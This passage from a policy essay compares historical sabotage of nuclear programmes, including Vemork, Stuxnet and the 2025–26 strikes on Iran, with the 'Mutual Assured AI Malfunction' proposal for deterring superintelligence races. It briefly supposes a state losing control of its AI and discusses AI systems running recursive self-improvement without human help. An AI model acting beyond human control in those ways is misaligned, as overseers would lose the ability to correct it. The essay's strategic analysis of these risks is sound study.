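Iran recovered quickly from Stuxnet. Warrick reports in *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) that International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cameras recorded workers removing more than a tenth of the installed centrifuges over six months, after which hundreds of new ones arrived. According to agency figures reported by Fox News, the number of working centrifuges fell from 4,920 in May 2009 to 3,772 in September 2010, then rose to 4,816 by early November.

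If the entire shortfall had lasted all 16 months and output had dropped in proportion, Iran would have lost just under four months' worth of enriched uranium at the old rate. Vemork lost five months' worth of heavy water to Gunnerside. The Iranian figure is a rough upper limit, and the actual loss at Natanz was probably much smaller, because Warrick found that production over the year had held steady or even risen slightly.

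The case for a longer delay is that Stuxnet limited how many centrifuges Iran could add. In February 2011 Albright's institute concluded that the worm had slowed the plant's expansion and used up scarce replacement machines. It thought Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type, according to the Iran Times. With 9,000 installed, about 1,000 lost to ordinary breakdowns and another 1,000 to Stuxnet, Iran would have had enough for only 1,000 to 4,000 more. On that view, the worm's real target was Iran's limited supply of centrifuge materials. But the institute also judged, in a passage that the newspaper Dawn quoted, that Stuxnet did not "even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium.

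Two studies from 2013 are more sceptical. Jon Lindsay argued that Stuxnet caused at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself", as quoted in the Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*. According to the same article, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013. Lindsay also argued that Stuxnet is evidence against the idea that cyberattacks favour the weak, because such weapons are so complex to build that they favour states that are already strong.

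In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, Barzashka (2013) called the evidence of Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argued that the worm may have helped Iran on balance, because it exposed weaknesses in the plant that the Iranians might otherwise have missed. Datamation's *Stuxnet May Have Strengthened Iran's Nuclear Capabilities* quotes her as saying that Iran increased its weapons potential "while the world thought its nuclear programme had been set back".

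Barzashka is right that nobody has shown exactly which machines Stuxnet broke, but the argument that Iran benefited is much weaker. Enrichment would have grown after 2010 even if Iran had kept to its existing plans, and the rise in the uranium stock is no measure of how much faster it would have grown without the worm. Albright's institute agreed that the uranium kept accumulating, so the dispute is narrower than it looks. Stuxnet probably delayed the plant's expansion by some months and had little effect on the stock of uranium.

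Counting centrifuges may also miss part of the sabotage's purpose. If Bush wanted to keep Israel from bombing Natanz, even a short delay could have helped. Israel did not bomb the site until 2025, though it had many other reasons to wait.

In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out that Stuxnet's makers had an easier task than a battlefield attacker because they did not need any particular centrifuge to fail on a particular day. They add that the effects of cyberattacks are often temporary, but expect artificial intelligence to change this by letting attackers do damage faster than the victim can repair it.

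Saboteurs returned to Natanz with cruder methods. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes a July 2020 explosion and fire that destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant, and a 2021 explosion and blackout that damaged more machines. Iran still enriched uranium to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

### The strikes on Iran since 2025

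On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined the 12-day campaign. A second war started on 28 February 2026. President Trump's stated aims included ensuring that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon (Sullivan, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, 2026). The two sides had a preliminary peace deal by mid-June, but American strikes were under way in July. American intelligence analysts did not expect the strikes to soften Iran's negotiating position (Asharq Al-Awsat, *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position*, 2026).

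The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three Iranian enrichment plants that outsiders knew to be running, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. There is little dispute about this damage, but assessments of the programme as a whole differ much more. *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025), from the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, lists Iran's programme among those Israel had incapacitated, along with Iraq's and Syria's. Officials and experts told the New York Times in August 2026 that the war might have slowed the programme but had not stopped it. One of them, Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations, said "the capability is largely still there", according to Jakes (2026), in *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program. Here's Where That Stands*.

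They differ largely because of the uranium that Iran had already enriched. Before the 2025 strikes it had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. According to ThePrint, the IAEA and Western governments believed in February 2026 that most of it was intact. Much of it was probably in tunnels at Isfahan that seem to have escaped serious damage. Gunnerside destroyed both Vemork's cells and the heavy water inside them, whereas the strikes on Iran wrecked the machines but apparently left most of the enriched uranium.

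Jakes reports that Iran could turn this stock into bomb material within a few weeks if it had working centrifuges, and it may have some. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Fuhrmann and Kreps warned in 2012 that Iran might have secret sites, which an attacker could not target.

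Iran has kept inspectors out of every bombed site since June 2025. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the interruption reverses cause and effect, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). The attackers now know less about the programme than before they struck. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) noted in June that the IAEA could not report on the size or location of the uranium stocks or on the state of the centrifuges. After Stuxnet, by contrast, IAEA cameras let outsiders count the centrifuges moved in and out, and after Gunnerside, London had agents near the plant. No one can yet credibly estimate how long the strikes delayed Iran's programme.

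That leaves the four cases as follows in December 2026.

| | War or peace | Covert or open | Time to recover | Target's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vemork, 1942–44 | War | Covert sabotage and open bombing | About five months after Gunnerside; production never resumed after the bombing | Repaired the plant and added guards, then moved the equipment to Germany |
| Osirak, 1981 | Peace | Open | Iraq never rebuilt the reactor | Started a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium |
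| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Peace | Covert | Six months to a year | Replaced the centrifuges and went on expanding |
| Strikes on Iran, since June 2025 | Began in peacetime, then war | Open | Unknown after 18 months | Shut inspectors out of the bombed sites and has not accounted for its enriched uranium |

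## What Vemork shows about sabotaging a rival's AI project

The best-known proposal for sabotaging AI projects is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former CEO of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. It argues that states will deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War balance in which neither nuclear power dared attack because the other could destroy it in return.

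### How MAIM would work

The argument starts with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone had it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, perhaps including ways to find submarines or shoot down missiles that could leave its rivals' nuclear weapons useless. The state might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone. Rivals would therefore have reason to fear the project whether or not the state kept control of it.

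Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) distinguish this from research in which AI only assists. They think a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close.

Rivals who wanted to prevent this could escalate in steps. They could first spy on the project to learn how far it had got, then covertly sabotage the training of a model, then openly launch cyberattacks on datacentres or their power supply. Physical strikes on datacentres would be a last resort. A state that expected all this would have less reason to race, because it would probably lose its investment before reaching superintelligence. To keep the threats from leading to war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build datacentres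 far from cities, let rivals see some of what happens inside them, and make clear in advance how they would escalate.

Readers have disagreed about whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that it is both. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states will be tempted to sabotage dangerous projects anyway, and they present MAIM as a way to make such sabotage less chaotic. They also say that the threat of sabotage can be "proportionate and justifiable" when a rival is bidding for complete power, and that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a rival's AIs were designing their successors entirely by themselves.

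Hendrycks and colleagues cite as precedents Stuxnet, the American debate in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Hendrycks and Khoja add the American attempts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. None of the target countries had nuclear weapons to retaliate with at the time, but the United States and China both have them now.

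Vemork is not among these precedents, and writers on AI seem to have made little use of it. Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) does discuss heavy water, partly with AI in mind, and helps explain why Vemork was such a good target.

### Whether AI has a chokepoint

Ord draws the requirements for a bomb as a tree, in which some branches are all necessary and others are alternatives. Heavy water is on only one of the alternative branches, so a bomb could be built without it. Germany needed it only because the Germans had ruled out graphite and made little progress with enrichment. To stop a project by removing an input, an attacker has to find one that every route still open to the project requires.

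For advanced AI, the obvious candidate is specialised chips, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to uranium. But the chips already in use are spread across many datacentres, whereas the nine men at Vemork had to reach only one cellar. In a commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, argued that MAIM's threat was not credible. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates their argument that, without nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory.

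Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects depend on datacentres that cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily built underground. They add that the supply chain for the best AI hardware is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. The supply chain is the better comparison with Vemork, because a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, make the most advanced chips.

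Even so, destroying those factories would mainly reduce the supply of future chips. Datacentres would keep the chips they had, just as German laboratories kept the heavy water they had already received. An attack would therefore slow a project most in its early years, when few governments would believe the project was dangerous enough to justify attacking. It would also cut off chip customers around the world, possibly including the attacker.

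Control of a scarce material may not last. According to Ord, the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war. But low-grade ore was so plentiful that they could not have kept uranium from other countries for long.

AI projects also have assets that are harder to destroy than heavy water. A trained model is a set of files, and its owners can keep copies in several places. Better algorithms are knowledge, and they let a developer do more with the chips that survive an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that developers could move training elsewhere, spread it over several sites or build protected datacentres underground.

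They also suggest that China might keep up by stealing an American model, without destroying anything. The French deprived Germany of Norway's heavy water by borrowing it in 1940, but a thief who copied a model would leave its developer with the original.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against all these threats would take a lot of time and effort that its developers would rather spend competing. This is reasonable for the next few years, since they describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. It is less convincing for a government that sees AI as vital to its survival, because the extra defences at Vemork after Freshman diverted little from German research.

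### What a rival could see

The Allies knew far more about the Vemork plant than about the German research it supplied. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) expects states to have a similar difficulty with AI. They can watch a rival's chips, computing power and datacentres, but important progress may come from new algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from data. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it had cost so little to develop.

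Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, wrongly conclude that China was racing to superintelligence, and attack, or that the United States might miss a new kind of model and do nothing. Vemork illustrates the first mistake quite well. Germany's rising demand for heavy water strongly suggested that it wanted a reactor, but was poor evidence that it was building a bomb.

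Even the arrival of superintelligence could be hard to recognise. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts it with the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, which British and American aircraft detected by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior American officials still doubted this evidence, and an intelligence recursion would leave none as definite.

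A recursion might also happen too fast for rivals to act. David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, argues that it could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that by most projections it would take months or years, which would give rivals time. They also say that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. As a remedy, they propose letting states verify where one another's chips are and inspect datacentres with the help of AI.

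They are right that MAIM did not create the information problem. But a false alarm does more harm when governments have already prepared to attack in response to an alarm. Arnold also objects that some of the verification tools do not exist yet. And an attack can end inspections, as the strikes on Iran did in 2025.

Better intelligence might not prevent an attack. The Allies bombed Vemork and sank the ferry even after their fear of a German bomb had eased. A government that thought superintelligence threatened its survival would be just as reluctant to rely on reassuring reports.

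### Racing a project that barely existed

The same fear had a much larger effect in the United States, where it helped start the Manhattan Project. Refugee physicists who thought they were in a race with Hitler pressed the government to build a bomb. Ord notes that the Americans spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of the effort, after the government fully committed, as in the three years before. Germany decided against a comparable effort in 1942, just as the American one was growing. So the Americans were racing a bomb project that barely existed, and they probably built nuclear weapons years before anyone otherwise would have.

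Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. The United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 a new estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, while the United States had about 40.

These cases suggest that a government worried about a rival's AI project should first find out whether the rival is racing. Otherwise it may speed up the development of the technology it fears. The Allies sabotaged Vemork while racing to build their own bomb, and they did both because they mistakenly believed Germany was racing too. Sabotage is therefore not necessarily more cautious than racing, even though it slows a rival down. Destroying Vemork also would not have slowed the Manhattan Project, which was far more advanced than the German project.

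The comparison is limited because the United States and China clearly both have large AI industries, whereas the Allies mostly imagined the German bomb project. It is now uncertain how close either country is to superintelligence and what its government would do with it. The two countries also know far more about each other's technology than the Allies knew about German physics, since Chinese companies publish many of their models and American companies sell access to theirs.

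### What a delay would be worth

Delaney counts a MAIM attack as successful only if it delays American AI development by at least six months. Gunnerside, the most successful of the Norwegian raids, deprived Germany of about five months of heavy-water production. Even if each month of lost production had delayed the German project by a month, the raid would have fallen just short of his threshold.

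How long an AI project took to recover would depend on what its attackers had hit. Developers could restore a deleted model from a backup almost at once. Rebuilding a destroyed datacentre would take much longer, but they might be able to use another one in the meantime. The damage could last longer still if an attacker tampered with a model, or merely claimed to have done so, because, as Delaney mentions, its owners might no longer trust it with military work. Stuxnet caused a little of the same distrust at Natanz.

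A short delay could also matter more in AI than it did in wartime Germany. The German physicists were years from a bomb, so five months made little difference. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a six-month delay to the United States would have erased its lead. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a small lead could become decisive during a recursion, a few months might matter a great deal.

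It also matters how the attacker uses those months. The Allies used theirs to win the war and build their own bomb, whereas MAIM is supposed to lead both sides to slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also emphasises this difference. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, but that a joint slowdown would be easier to negotiate if China slowed its own work too. The Allies raced ahead, and neither Britain nor the United States considered giving up its own nuclear research in return for an end to Germany's.

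### Threats and retaliation

The Allies did not warn Germany before they attacked, and they never offered to leave Vemork alone if heavy-water production stopped. The failed glider landing alerted the Germans, but they kept producing heavy water. This is weak evidence that threats fail, because Germany was already at war and could not have ended the war by closing a factory.

The best evidence for MAIM at Vemork comes from the aftermath of the bombing. The Germans stopped production there even though the cells had survived, presumably because they expected the bombers to come back. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works in this way, with a state holding back because it expects rivals to keep disrupting its project, rather than because it fears retaliation, as under MAD. But the Germans gave up only on the site, and continued their reactor experiments for another year and a half.

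Repeated disruption would be far riskier in peacetime. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use similar American warnings to argue that a threat can deter even if its exact trigger is unclear. They note that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the warnings are vague. This example helps their critics at least as much, because if vague nuclear threats can protect a power grid, they can probably protect datacentres.

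The critics also doubt that a country could tell when to attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a rival could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of them alarming enough to start a war over. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the start of an intelligence recursion as a red line, and argue that minor sabotage could warn a rival before anything worse happened. Delaney finds some merit in this, but notes that a recursion might also begin gradually.

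Wildeford and Delaney also object that a state might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage disables a project whether or not its owners can identify the saboteur. They are right about the damage, but the victim would still want to punish someone, which is why the Gunnerside party wore British uniforms. An anonymous attack on a datacentre could bring retaliation against a country that had nothing to do with it.

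*Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects become well protected against hackers and covert saboteurs, only the threat of missiles will be left, and the balance will be dangerously unstable. Something similar happened at Vemork, where better defences ruled out a second Gunnerside and the Allies turned to bombing. The bombing killed civilians and destroyed much less heavy water than Gunnerside had.

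Rehman and his colleagues also question why the threat would deter anyone. A state that stops its project to avoid sabotage loses roughly what it would lose if the project were sabotaged, so it might as well keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that threats could still push the state towards safer research methods and make it spend money on protection. They also doubt that any state would keep racing despite the threat. The first two effects are plausible, but they would only slow the race, which is less than MAIM was originally meant to achieve.

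Mazarr quotes the RAND commentary's warning that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so he thinks no single moment would justify an attack. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States hide, disperse and defend its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make AI projects more resilient. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think that secretive, heavily protected projects would cause panic, and that states will feel safer if they can see and disable one another's projects.

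Vemork does little to settle that disagreement, because only one side was vulnerable. Germany could not reach the American reactors, so the Allies never had to consider whether attacking Vemork might lead to retaliation against their own project.

Delaney roughly estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM would work. The Norwegian attacks have some bearing on the second estimate, since they show how much a determined enemy can damage a well-chosen target, but almost no bearing on the third, because the Allies never gave Germany the chance to back down.
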